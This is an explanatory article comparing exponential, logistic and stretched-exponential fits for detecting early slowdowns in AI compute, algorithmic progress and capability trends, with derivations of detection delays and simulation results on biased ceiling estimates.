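# Can curve fits detect a slowdown in AI compute or algorithmic progress early? Stretched-exponential, logistic and exponential fits compared

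## The three curves and what it means to detect a slowdown

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often begin with a growth series, which records over several years how much computing power developers use to train their models, how efficient their training methods are, or what the finished models can do. A forecaster fits a curve to the series and extends it. The curve is usually a pure exponential, which grows by a constant factor per unit of time. No exponential trend lasts forever, so it matters when growth begins to slow. A forecaster can keep the exponential and wait for new data to fall below it, or fit a curve that allows for slowing, such as a logistic or stretched exponential, and check whether it fits better. The second approach may not give an earlier warning once false alarms are counted against it.

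People already base plans and policies on these extrapolations. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dispute that the growth is exponential and point out that such forecasts influence policy and people's education and career choices. A typical projection, in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), fits a straight line to the logarithms of METR's figures for ten GPT models and extends it to the end of 2030, five years past the last data point. Over that period, a small change in the growth rate has a large effect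 on the result. A quantity grows about 380-fold in five years if it doubles every seven months, but 64-fold if it doubles every ten.

### Growth rate, slowdown and saturation

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A pure exponential is a straight line on this scale. Its slope is the growth rate, g = d(ln y)/dt, and its doubling time is ln 2/g, or about 0.69/g. A doubling time of seven months corresponds to a growth rate of 1.19 per year, which multiplies the quantity by about 3.3 every year.

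Here, a slowdown means a lasting fall in the growth rate. Yearly additions can still increase during a slowdown. For example, a quantity that goes from 100 to 200 in one year and to 320 in the next adds more in the second year, but its annual growth falls from 100% to 60%. Saturation means that growth approaches a ceiling. It always involves a slowdown, but a slowdown can continue indefinitely without a ceiling. The difference matters for planning because a slowdown without a ceiling only delays when a series reaches a given threshold, whereas a ceiling below the threshold means the series never reaches it.

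### The three equations

The pure exponential is

y(t) = y₀ · exp(rt)

with two parameters, the starting level y₀ and the growth rate r. The growth rate is r at every date. No value of either parameter describes a slowdown.

The logistic curve goes back to the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who in 1838 added limited resources to the exponential model of population. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write it as a differential equation, dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L), whose solution is

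y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀))).

Here L is the ceiling, k the initial growth rate and t₀ the date of the inflection point, when absolute growth is fastest. Dividing the differential equation by y gives the growth rate, k(1 − y/L), which falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling that the series has reached. At one percent of the ceiling, the growth rate has lost one percent of its initial value, too little to see in real data. At a tenth of the ceiling it has lost a tenth, and at the inflection point, where y is half of L, it has lost half. Once a logistic slowdown becomes visible, it therefore proceeds quickly. Going from a tenth of the ceiling to half takes (ln 9)/k, a little over three of the original doubling times, or about 22 months for a series that used to double every seven months.

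The logistic is the best-known sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, but not the only one. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) also describes the Gompertz curve, whose inflection point typically lies below half the ceiling. A forecaster who picks one sigmoid over another is therefore assuming something about how growth will end.

The stretched exponential is

y(t) = y₀ · exp((t/τ)^β), with β between 0 and 1,

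where τ sets the time scale and β the amount of bending. Its growth rate is (β/τ) · (t/τ)^(β−1), which is proportional to t^(β−1). At β = 1 this is constant and the curve is a pure exponential. Above 1 the growth rate rises, and physicists then speak of a compressed exponential. Below 1 it falls steadily but never reaches zero. With β = 0.5 the growth rate halves every time the age of the process quadruples. With β = 0.85 each doubling of the age takes off only a tenth, and the growth rate needs a hundredfold increase in age to halve.

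That last value comes from Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska (2024), who fitted world population from 1970 to 2023 in *Global population* and found β = 0.85 ± 0.03. Their curve captures the slowdown of those decades, but when they extend it, population reaches 11.3 billion in 2050 and almost 20 billion in 2100. They report that other kinds of models give between 6.4 and 14.5 billion for 2100. A stretched exponential can show that growth is slowing, but it rises without limit, so it cannot produce a peak or plateau or predict when saturation will occur.

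Near the start of a bend, a curve with a ceiling can be very hard to tell apart from one without. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025) studies the equation dy/dt = (y/τ) · exp(Ky), where y is population relative to its starting level. With K = −0.032, its solution stays within four percent of the stretched exponential for 1970 to 2023. When Ky is small, exp(Ky) is nearly 1 + Ky, and substituting that gives the logistic equation. With the same K, the two equations give almost the same curve over five decades of data, but the logistic one has a ceiling at about 31 times the 1970 population and the original has none.

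### The choice of time zero

Unlike the other two curves, the stretched exponential has a shape that depends on the year from which the forecaster counts. Changing the starting year changes only y₀ in an exponential and only t₀ in a logistic. In a stretched exponential, t is an age counted from that year, and the growth rate depends on the proportional increase in that age.

Rzoska and Drozd-Rzoska (2022), in *Global Population Growth as Socio-Economic Soft Matter System Dynamics Evolution*, explicitly measure time from a reference year, t_ref. They plot the logarithm of the growth rate against the logarithm of t − t_ref. A stretched exponential then appears as a straight line with slope β − 1, so linear regression yields β. But changing t_ref changes the spacing of the points along the horizontal axis, which changes the slope.

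In an invented example, the growth rate of a series falls by ten percent over ten years. If time zero is two years before the start of that decade, the fall corresponds to β = 0.94. If it is ten years before, β is 0.85, and if it is thirty years before, β is 0.63. If it is a hundred years before, no positive β fits, because the growth rate of a stretched exponential always falls more slowly than 1/t and can lose at most nine percent between years 100 and 110. Moving time zero further back therefore reduces how much slowdown the curve can fit, until it is almost as inflexible as an exponential.

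A value of β means little without its reference year, t_ref. For world population, Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska generally count from 12,000 BC, but they count from the onset of the phenomenon when they treat a local anomaly. Zaccone and Trachenko count from 1970 for the recent slowdown. AI has no agreed starting year either. The first neural networks, the deep-learning boom of the early 2010s and the first GPT model are all defensible choices. A forecaster can instead estimate t_ref as part of the fit, as *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) does for eight centuries of small arms. It fits exponentials of squared and cubed time, which are accelerating relatives of the stretched exponential. But estimating t_ref adds a fourth parameter, and β and t_ref can then compensate for each other.

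The name "stretched exponential" also causes some confusion. In physics it usually means the decaying form exp(−(t/τ)^β), which describes, for example, how an electric charge drains away. One minus that expression rises from 0 to 1 and levels off, so it does have a ceiling. Forecasters call this the Weibull curve, and Tsai and colleagues class it as S-shaped. Laherrere and Sornette's *Stretched Exponential Distributions in Nature and Economy* uses "stretched exponential" for a probability distribution of sizes, such as those of oil fields or cities, rather than for growth over time.

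### What counts as a detection

Because the exponential has no slowdown parameter, a forecaster who uses it can detect a slowdown only by its failure. New data have to fall below the range that the forecast allowed for. How soon this happens depends on the width of the range, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, supply a formula for it. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift: each year it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock with standard deviation K. If the forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast h years ahead, in units of the estimated K², is

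(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (h + h²/m).

The term h reflects the accumulated shocks. The term h²/m reflects the error in the estimated drift, which grows with each year of the forecast. The factor in front corrects for K also being an estimate.

This can be turned into a rule that detects a slowdown when progress falls below a range that a series on an unchanged trend would breach on the slow side one time in twenty. Farmer and Lafond's figures for transistors are a yearly fall in log cost of 0.50 and a K of 0.24. If that fall halved, the expected shortfall would leave a range estimated from ten yearly changes after about four and a half years. For DRAM memory chips, with a fall of 0.45 and a K of 0.38, the same test would take some 230 years, because the range widens almost as fast as the slowed series falls behind the old trend. Using all 36 yearly changes in the DRAM record shortens this to about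 ten and a half years. The exponential can therefore be tolerable or useless for detecting a slowdown, depending on noise and the length of the record. The detection times also depend on the error model. If each year's deviation from the trend did not carry over to the next, the range would be narrower at long horizons and the slowdown would be detected sooner.

The stretched exponential and the logistic allow a more direct rule because both include the exponential as a special case. The stretched exponential reduces to it when β = 1, and the logistic does when its ceiling L is infinite. A forecaster can flag a slowdown when the fitted β is below 1 at a stated confidence level, or when a finite ceiling improves the fit by more than a stated margin. The choice of threshold matters because flagging the slightest downward bend would catch slowdowns early, but most of the alarms would be false.

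A fair comparison therefore has to equalize the rules' false alarm rates first. Each rule gets the same data, cut off at the same date, and a threshold set so that it raises a false alarm on the same share of truly exponential series, say one in twenty. That share has to cover the whole monitoring period, because every new data point is another chance for a false alarm, and a rule with a five percent risk each year has a much larger risk over a decade. The rules can then be compared on series that do slow down, using the detection delay, which is the time from the start of the slowdown to the flag.

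The growth rate of a logistic curve declines from the first day, so the start of a slowdown has to be set by convention. One might date it from when the growth rate has fallen by a tenth from its initial value. How much one can learn from a short, noisy record before that point is a mathematical question, and Sandberg and colleagues are pessimistic about it.

### How forecasters compare fits

Most fitting procedures minimise the sum of squared errors, so the result depends on whether the curve is fitted to raw values or their logarithms. If a curve misses values of 4 and 160 by 25% each, the squared errors on the raw scale are 1 and 1,600, so the latest and largest values dominate the fit. On a logarithmic scale, the two misses count equally. METR fitted its trend to logarithms, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the raw values and acknowledge that the resulting errors are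 not directly comparable.

A curve with more parameters will nearly always fit past data at least as well as one with fewer. In the physics paper *Dynamical crossover between stretched- and compressed-exponential relaxation in a photoexcited crystal* (2025), a stretched exponential followed the measurements more closely than a logistic curve, but it had three free parameters and the logistic had two. Information criteria penalize extra parameters. For a model with p parameters and n data points, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) is 2p − 2 ln(likelihood), and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is p · ln(n) − 2 ln(likelihood). The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under the fitted model, and a lower score is better.

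For the 15 frontier models that Ge and colleagues took from METR's data, adding one parameter improves AIC only if it reduces the sum of squared errors by more than about 12 percent, and BIC only if it reduces it by more than about 17 percent. A stretched exponential with a free time zero has two additional parameters, which raises the thresholds to 23 percent for AIC and 30 percent for BIC.

These penalties imply a false-alarm rate, though they are not designed to control it. By the usual large-sample approximation, AIC prefers a curve with one unnecessary bend parameter in about 16 percent of truly straight series. The bend points downwards in half of those, so a single look at the data has about an eight percent chance of a false alarm. For BIC with 15 points, the chance is about five percent. Comparing "lower AIC" with a five percent forecast range therefore gives the bendable curve an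 advantage.

Testing on later data avoids some of these difficulties. The forecaster hides the end of the series, fits each curve to the rest, and scores the predictions against the hidden data. Farmer and Lafond call this hindcasting, and with a window of five yearly changes they made 8,212 such forecasts across 53 technologies. AI series are far shorter. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) starts with windows that give each curve four or five data points, predicts everything after them, then adds one observation and repeats. This is a good test of forecasting, but the curve with the best average score can still be late to reflect a change in trend.

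### The AI series

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Money, chips and electricity limit it. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better data as well as better algorithms towards it. Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly and have to infer it by comparing models of different dates and sizes, which makes the series noisier than the one for compute.

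Pretraining loss, also reported as log-perplexity, measures how badly a base model (one not yet trained further for particular uses) predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Loss cannot fall below zero, so a flattening loss curve need not mean that the underlying progress has slowed. Ge and colleagues note a similar problem with test scores, since accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent and has to level off even if models keep improving. METR's time horizon avoids this problem because it has no upper limit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) defines it as the time humans need to complete the tasks that a model can solve on its own with 50 percent probability. GPT-4's time horizon is about four minutes.

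Forecasters who set a ceiling on such a series do not always get it from a curve fit. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* includes a maximum for algorithmic progress, and the default range for that maximum comes from an internal poll.

No published work appears to fit a stretched exponential to any AI series. Tsai and colleagues reviewed 25 technology-forecasting studies that tested their methods on held-back data. S-shaped curves occur sixteen times in those studies, exponential laws nine times, and the stretched exponential not at all. The closest match is a power law of the form a + b(t + t₀)^p, one of eight curves in Epoch AI's comparison of capability trends. Applied to the logarithm of the time horizon, it belongs to the same family of curves, with p in place of β. But Epoch AI was looking for acceleration and required p to be greater than 1, so its curve could not bend downwards.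 The case for or against the stretched exponential as an early warning for AI therefore has to rest on its mathematics, worked examples and its record with other series.

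## What the mathematics allows: how much of a slowdown is visible before it happens

Far below its ceiling L, the logistic curve y = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀))) nearly equals the exponential L · exp(k(t − t₀)). Its slowdown can be measured as the gap below this early trend. Dividing the curve by the trend gives 1 / (1 + exp(k(t − t₀))), which equals 1 − y/L, so the percentage by which the curve falls below the trend equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is 10% below the trend. At the inflection point, which is half the ceiling, it is 50% below, a gap of 0.30 orders of magnitude (OOM, or factors of ten).

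The time between these stages depends only on k, because the ratio y/(L − y) grows exponentially at rate k throughout. If a series grows fivefold a year at first (k = ln 5), it takes ln 9 / ln 5, or about 1.4 years, to climb from 10% to 50% of the ceiling, and another 1.4 years to reach 90%.

| Share of ceiling reached | Years from inflection point | Gap below early trend (OOM) | Current growth per year |
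|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.9 | 0.004 | 4.9× |
| 10% | −1.4 | 0.05 | 4.3× |
| 25% | −0.7 | 0.12 | 3.3× |
| 50% | 0 | 0.30 | 2.2× |
| 75% | +0.7 | 0.60 | 1.5× |
| 90% | +1.4 | 1.00 | 1.2× |

Growth nearly stops less than three years after the curve falls 10% below its early exponential, a gap that ordinary scatter can easily hide. In practice the visible gap is even smaller, because forecasters don't observe the early exponential. They fit a straight line to the logarithms of the data, and the line tilts to follow the bend. With evenly spaced, noise-free data from the last four years, the latest value is only about 5% below the fitted line when it reaches a tenth of the ceiling, and about 27% below at the inflection point, where the true gap is 50%.

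### Why early growth reveals little about the ceiling

These figures assume that the slowdown follows a logistic path. Sandberg and colleagues drop that assumption and write any sigmoid as

dy/dt = k · H(y) · y,

where H is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. For the logistic, H = 1 − y/L. Rearranging the equation gives H = (dy/dt)/(k · y), the current growth rate as a share of the original one. Early data fix k well, since H is then close to 1 and the series grows at very nearly the rate k. For the same reason they contain little information about H, whose small departure from 1 disappears in the noise of the measured growth rate.

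The ceiling depends on H at high values of y, so even a good estimate of H at low values cannot determine it without an assumption about H's shape. For a logistic, H is a straight line, so its downward slope can be extended to zero to find L, and three noise-free values of y determine the whole curve. But Sandberg and colleagues also consider H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), which stays at 1 until the series reaches half its ceiling and then falls in a straight line to zero. Below L/2 the series is a pure exponential, so even infinitely many noise-free observations from that period are equally compatible with every ceiling more than twice the highest value observed.

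A limit of this kind also slows growth quickly once it starts to bind. Above L/2, the series follows a logistic with an initial growth rate of 2k. A series that had been growing fivefold a year would go from half its ceiling to 90% of it in about eight months, and its growth rate would by then be a fifth of the original. A shortage that has no effect until a resource runs out could produce this pattern.

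Even data that reach the inflection point do not determine the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues draw a set of curves that are identical up to that point but have different ceilings, because H falls more or less steeply afterwards. If the ordinary logistic levels off at 1, the curves whose damping becomes 1.5, 2 and 3 times as steep level off at 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67. They also give a reason to expect such changes in real series. The standard account of how a technology spreads divides its users into innovators, early adopters, an early and a late majority, and laggards, and the early data come entirely from the first two groups. If the later groups behave differently, those data contain no information about the inflection point or the ceiling, and a logistic fit gives what Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty".

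A growth curve can bend downwards without a ceiling. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* examines the generalised logistic model dC/dt = r · C^α · (1 − C/K), where C is the cumulative number of cases, K the final size of the epidemic and α an exponent between 0 and 1. With α below 1, the relative growth rate falls as C rises, even if K is infinite. The paper proves that a perfect record of new cases would determine both α and K. They would be harder to separate using a short, noisy record, because a low exponent and a nearby ceiling both bend the curve downwards.

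Early data can rule out low ceilings. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* fits a form of the logistic to the early growth of tumour spheroids, small balls of cancer cells, and finds their maximum size "one-sided identifiable": it must exceed the sizes already observed, but the data set no upper limit. For a forecaster, a series that is still straight is evidence against a ceiling just above it but no evidence about one a thousand times higher.

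### When the information about the ceiling arrives

Fisher information measures how strongly the probability of the data depends on a parameter. Its inverse is a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate of that parameter. When the errors are independent, with standard deviation σ, each observation adds to the Fisher information the square of the curve's sensitivity to the parameter, divided by σ².

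Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, derive the sensitivities of the logistic to its growth rate k, starting level and ceiling L. On a logarithmic scale, the sensitivity to k is t(1 − y/L), where y is the value of the series and t is the time since the start of the record, and the sensitivity to ln L is very nearly y/L. As the series climbs, the factor 1 − y/L shrinks and y/L grows, and the two are equal at the inflection point. Sandberg and colleagues report the same shift for a sigmoid growth model, in which early observations determine k and are largely insensitive to L, and the reverse holds after the inflection point. Because information depends on the square of the sensitivity, an observation at one percent of the ceiling provides 1/2,500 as much information about L as one at the inflection point.

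Sharp and colleagues show the effect with synthetic data based on a coral reef that regrew after damage. They estimated two parameters at a time and treated the others as known. When they used observations from only the early and middle stages, the range of plausible ceilings was extremely wide. When they used only the middle and late stages, they could not determine the growth rate and the starting level.

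To apply the same calculation to the fivefold series, suppose it yields ten observations a year for four years, scattered around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude (a factor of two). If the series has just reached a tenth of its ceiling, the standard error of the estimated ceiling is more than three orders of magnitude. At the inflection point it is still about half an order of magnitude, or a factor of three. These are large-sample approximations, and the first is far too large to take literally, but it means that a logistic fit at that stage cannot distinguish a ceiling ten times the present level from one ten thousand times the present level.

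### Outside knowledge that helps

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that forecasters use facts from outside the series. One such fact is the growth rate, k, which theory or an older record might fix. Fixing k improved the estimates of the ceiling, L, in their numerical experiment, because a slightly lower growth rate could no longer compensate for a higher ceiling. In the example above, knowing both the growth rate and the level of the early trend would halve the standard errors, to about 0.27 OOM at the inflection point and 1.6 OOM at a tenth of the ceiling, which is still too large for the early estimate to be useful.

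Independent knowledge of the ceiling helps much more. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, and the number of people each case infects implies an even lower limit. A forecaster who knows L can compute y/L and calculate when the slowdown will come instead of waiting to detect it. Even a rough estimate of L is useful. For a series growing fivefold a year, an error of a factor of two in the ceiling moves the inflection point by ln 2 / ln 5 years, about five months, and an error of a factor of ten moves it by 1.4 years. These calculations assume that the shape of the curve is right. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once y exceeds a third of L, but they would trust it only where L comes from independent evidence.

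The third kind of knowledge they consider is symmetry. If absolute growth rises and falls symmetrically around its peak, the ceiling is twice the level at the inflection point, and the second half of the curve is the first half rotated 180 degrees. The rest of the path is then predictable, but only after the inflection point. By then, a series that initially grew fivefold a year has slowed to 2.2-fold a year.

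Without such knowledge, early estimates of L tend to drift towards twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating these estimates as lower bounds if the damping grows at least in proportion to y, and as upper bounds if it sets in quickly at low levels. A forecaster must know something about H to choose between the two.

### How a stretched exponential responds to a sudden break

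In a stretched exponential, the exponent β and the age of the process determine how quickly the growth rate falls. With β = 0.5, the growth rate halves when the age quadruples, so a ten-year-old process takes another thirty years to slow to half its current rate. No value of β between 0 and 1 can make the growth rate halve within a year or two at that age.

A sudden slowdown therefore shows up as a gradual fall in β. If a series grows fivefold a year for ten years and 2.5-fold a year after that, and a forecaster fits a stretched exponential to the logarithms of the whole record, with time zero at its start, the best-fitting β is about 0.97 one year after the break, 0.92 after two years and 0.78 after five, even with noise-free data. The fitted curve also overstates current growth, putting it at about 4.3-fold a year two years after the break and 3.2-fold after five. Because the curve spreads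 the change over the whole record, it shows a mild slowdown before the break, when growth was constant, and too little slowdown after it.

This makes β a poor measure of how much growth has changed, though a value reliably below 1 would still indicate a slowdown. How soon the estimate can become reliable depends on the scatter in the data, and a limit applies to every method.

### The shortest possible delay

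To find that limit, give the forecaster every advantage: the old trend, the date of the break and the size of the scatter. The only unknown is Δ, the fall in the slope on the logarithmic scale. At time s after the break, the series lies Δ · s below the old trend on average, and each observation scatters around that value with standard deviation σ. The best estimate of Δ is the slope of a line through the origin fitted to these gaps, and its standard error is σ divided by the square root of the sum of s². With n observations a year for T years, the sum is about n · T³/3. The expected test statistic is Δ divided by the standard error. Setting it equal to a required value z and solving for T gives

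T = (3z²σ² / (nΔ²))^(1/3).

If growth falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, Δ is 0.30 OOM a year. With ten observations a year and z = 2, the delay is about 1.5 years if the scatter is 0.5 OOM and 1.1 years if it is 0.3 OOM. (The AI compute section covers the scatter and breaks in actual AI data.) Because of the cube root, collecting eight times as many observations only halves the delay. Halving the scatter shortens it by 37%, and a break half as large takes 59% longer to detect.

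Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, arrive at the same law for machines whose sensor readings start to drift. They approximate the expected delay as (6b/Δ²)^(1/3), where b is the alarm threshold, time is counted in observations and scatter is set to 1. Substituting b = z²/2 gives the formula above.

The delays of 1.5 and 1.1 years are still too short for reliable detection, because a test statistic with an expected value of 2 exceeds a threshold of 2 only half the time. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) uses 3.3 in place of 2 to obtain a 90% chance of detection in environmental records. Using 3.3 here raises the delays to 2.1 and 1.5 years. The paper also treats the starting level as unknown, which changes the 3 in the formula to 12 and lengthens the delays by a further 59%.

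Errors that persist from one observation to the next lengthen the wait further. If each deviation has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the wait grows by a factor of about 1.44. In one of Weatherhead and colleagues' examples, it rises from 16.3 to 23.4 years. The extreme case is Farmer and Lafond's random walk, in which shocks never fade. The wait then becomes (zK/Δ)², where K is the size of a year's shock, and extra observations within the year don't shorten it. With K = 0.3 OOM, detecting the same break would take about four years.

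### Why fits to real data need longer

Forecasters have to estimate the old trend from the years before the break. If those years number P, and T_min is the delay from the formula, the delay becomes

T = T_min · P / (P − T_min).

With ten years of earlier data, the wait rises only from 1.5 years to about 1.8. With four years, it rises to 2.4. If the earlier record is no longer than T_min, the forecaster can never detect the slowdown with the required confidence, however long they wait, because the old slope remains too uncertain to compare with the new one. Short series with large scatter can come close to this.

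The date of the break is usually unknown too, so the forecaster has to try many dates and keep the one with the strongest signal. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022) explain in *Detecting A Single Change-point* that the maximum over many dates is larger by chance than the value at any single date, so the threshold has to be higher. The higher threshold delays detection. Monitoring a series as it grows raises the same problem. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls the trade-off between false alarms and delay a central problem in designing monitoring procedures.

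Cao and colleagues give a minimum expected delay for a given false-alarm rate. If a rule runs for γ observations on average before its first false alarm, its expected delay is at least about (6 · ln γ / Δ²)^(1/3), again with scatter set to 1. This is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, but it gives a useful scale. For ten observations a year and one false alarm in twenty years, γ is 200, and the minimum is about 2.1 years with a scatter of 0.5 OOM and 1.5 years with 0.3. They assume that the trend before the change is known, so a forecaster who also has to estimate it will do worse.

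A change in trend is easier to detect when researchers know when to expect it, as they did with ozone. International controls on damaging chemicals gave scientists a reason to expect the decline of the ozone layer to ease from a particular time. *On detection of turnaround and recovery in trend for ozone* (Reinsel, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2002) specified that date in advance and used the data on both sides of it. The paper estimated that a change in the trend would be detectable within about seven to eight years, but that establishing that ozone was actually increasing would take roughly 15 to 25 years, depending on the hemisphere. Similarly, a forecaster can show that growth has slowed much more easily than that it is about to stop.

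When the date of a slowdown is unknown, a method can also detect a real change but date it wrongly. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz point out that a change in slope is hard to locate in time, because neighbouring dates fit almost equally well. If the slope changes twice and the method allows only one change, it can place that change between the two. In their example, the slope changes at observations 400 and 600, and the method would place a single change at 500 even without noise.

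They also find that first detections exaggerate the change. In simulations of a shift in average level, the estimated shift was 62% too large on average when the chance of detection was about 50%, because noise had enlarged the estimate in the cases that crossed the threshold. The bias fell to 6–7% when the chance of detection exceeded 97%. Noise will likewise usually make a slowdown flagged at the earliest possible moment look more severe than it is.

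### When a bending curve beats a forecast-error check

A logistic or a stretched exponential avoids the search over break dates because its shape determines where the bend goes, but that shape does not exactly match the real slowdown. The resulting loss of detection power can be calculated from the correlation between the two bends, after removing the part that a straight line could fit. The table shows detection delays for the break from fivefold to 2.5-fold growth, with ten observations a year and ten years of data before the break unless the row specifies otherwise. The calculation assumes that the fitted bends are small and that the data are tested only once, with a threshold of 2. Each cell gives the delay in years for a 50% chance of detection, followed by the delay for a 90% chance.

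| Method | Scatter 0.5 OOM | Scatter 0.3 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Known old trend, known break date | 1.5 / 2.1 | 1.1 / 1.5 |
| Estimated old trend, known break date | 1.8 / 2.6 | 1.2 / 1.7 |
| The same with only four earlier years | 2.4 / 4.3 | 1.4 / 2.4 |
| Logistic | 1.8 / 3.1 | 1.2 / 1.8 |
| Stretched exponential | 2.5 / 3.5 | 1.8 / 2.5 |

The logistic detects this break surprisingly well, even though the break is not logistic. For a series growing fivefold a year, the logistic's bend away from exponential growth is five times smaller with each year further back, so nearly all of it falls in the most recent data, where a new break also has its effect. The stretched exponential spreads its curvature over the whole record, which dilutes the signal. In continuous monitoring, though, the logistic's concentration on recent data is a weakness, because each new year brings a nearly fresh chance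 of a false alarm. It therefore needs a higher threshold than the one used in the table. Detecting the break also does not show that the logistic's ceiling is real, since the series in this example keeps growing 2.5-fold a year indefinitely.

How a forecast-error check compares with these delays depends on how the forecaster runs it. Waiting for a single observation to fall two standard deviations below a known trend is slow. The gap takes 3.3 years to reach that size with a scatter of 0.5 OOM and 2.0 years with 0.3, and either bending curve has an even chance of detecting the break sooner. The forecaster can instead use a cumulative-sum check, which keeps a running total of the errors that stays near zero while the trend holds and grows once it changes. With a known break date, an unweighted sum of the errors replaces the 3 in the minimum-delay formula with 4, which lengthens the delay by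 only 10%. Cao and colleagues similarly found in simulations that procedures designed for a sudden jump detected a change in slope about as fast as their own, though they dated it less accurately. They advise against using differences between successive observations, as a forecaster who watches growth rates directly does, because differencing doubles the variance of the noise.

So when growth breaks suddenly after a long and steady trend, fitting a bending curve detects the slowdown little better than a well-run error check. It does better when growth has been slowing all along. Suppose a series rises by seven orders of magnitude in ten years along a stretched exponential with β = 0.85. Its growth falls from about sevenfold a year at the end of the first year to about fourfold at the end of the tenth. With ten observations a year and a scatter of 0.5 orders of magnitude, a stretched-exponential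 fit to the whole record gives an expected test statistic of about 2.0. Fitting an exponential to the first eight years and averaging the errors of the last two gives only about 1.4, because the slowdown has already flattened the fitted trend. The latest observation alone gives about 0.65.

This advantage remains even with a poor choice of time zero. Moving it ten years too early lowers the best-fitting β from 0.85 to about 0.4 but reduces the test statistic by at most about three percent, because the two curves bend in almost the same way over a single decade.

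## Simulations in which the true curve is known

Researchers can measure the error of a fit by generating artificial data from a known curve, fitting only the early part and comparing the result with the true curve. Sandberg and colleagues did this with a logistic curve that has a ceiling of 1 and a growth rate of 1 per unit of time. They took five points, from five units to one unit before the inflection point, and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then estimated the ceiling by Bayesian updating, initially treating all values from 0 to 2 as equally likely and then reweighting them by how well they explained the data. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also estimated the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it.

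These averages understate the problem. The middle of the starting range was 1, the true ceiling, so data with no information would have produced a perfect average. The upper limit of 2 also ruled out large overestimates. Knowing the growth rate removed most of the bias but raised the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.14 to 0.19. If these standard deviations measure the spread between runs, the typical error of a single run was almost the same either way, at 0.19 with the growth rate known and 0.18 without.

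### Why logistic fits warn too soon

In a second simulation, Sandberg and colleagues modelled an infection spreading through a population and refitted a logistic curve as cases accumulated. The estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real inflection, at around time 20. Until then, a forecaster who refitted the curve every month would conclude each time that absolute growth was peaking about then. Each fit would also wrongly imply a severe slowdown, with the growth rate already halved.

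A rough calculation with the fivefold series used earlier shows how noise can produce this pattern. Suppose the series has reached a tenth of its ceiling, with ten observations a year for four years and scatter of a factor of two. A logistic fit estimates the share of the ceiling reached, y/L, from a slight bend at the end of the record. The true share is 0.1, but the standard error is about 0.8. In about 45% of samples, noise bends the data upwards and the best fit has no ceiling. In the rest, the data bend downwards, mostly because of noise, and the median fitted ceiling is a little over twice the current level, although the true ceiling is ten times the current level. A logistic curve with a ceiling of twice the current level has its inflection point at the present day. A forecaster who considers only fits with a ceiling will therefore tend to place the inflection point near the present,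 regardless of its true date.

A stretched exponential errs in the other direction, understating a slowdown that is already severe. When the same series reaches its real inflection point, it is growing 2.2-fold a year. A stretched exponential fitted to the four years of data, with time zero at the start of the record, would have a β of about 0.87 and put current growth at about 3.7-fold a year. With this much scatter, neither curve could reliably detect the slowdown even at that point, because the expected bend in both fits is less than one standard error from a straight line.

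In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) measured the bias of logistic fits at each stage of growth. For each stage, he generated 10,000 artificial series with 50 annual observations, a growth rate of 0.3 per year and scatter of roughly ten percent early in the curve. When the data ended at five percent of the ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 0.4 times the true value. The median estimate put the inflection point seven years away, when it was actually ten. These two errors are equivalent, because a quantity growing at that rate multiplies by about 2.5 in three years. For a series that doubles every seven months, the same error would mean estimating that the inflection point was 21 months away when it was actually 30.

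The bias lasted until the data reached 30–40% of the ceiling. It also appeared with Gompertz curves and with other kinds of noise, but estimates of the growth rate stayed approximately unbiased.

Those results come from a fitting method that matches the noise in the simulation. Wagenvoort also tried ordinary nonlinear least squares on the raw values, a common choice in practice. The median estimated ceiling improved to 0.7 times the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 20 times the true value, compared with 0.2 to 0.55 for the matched method. A few enormous ceiling estimates pulled the average forecast far too high, although the median forecast was too low. An average over many fits can therefore hide that most of them indicate a slowdown too early.

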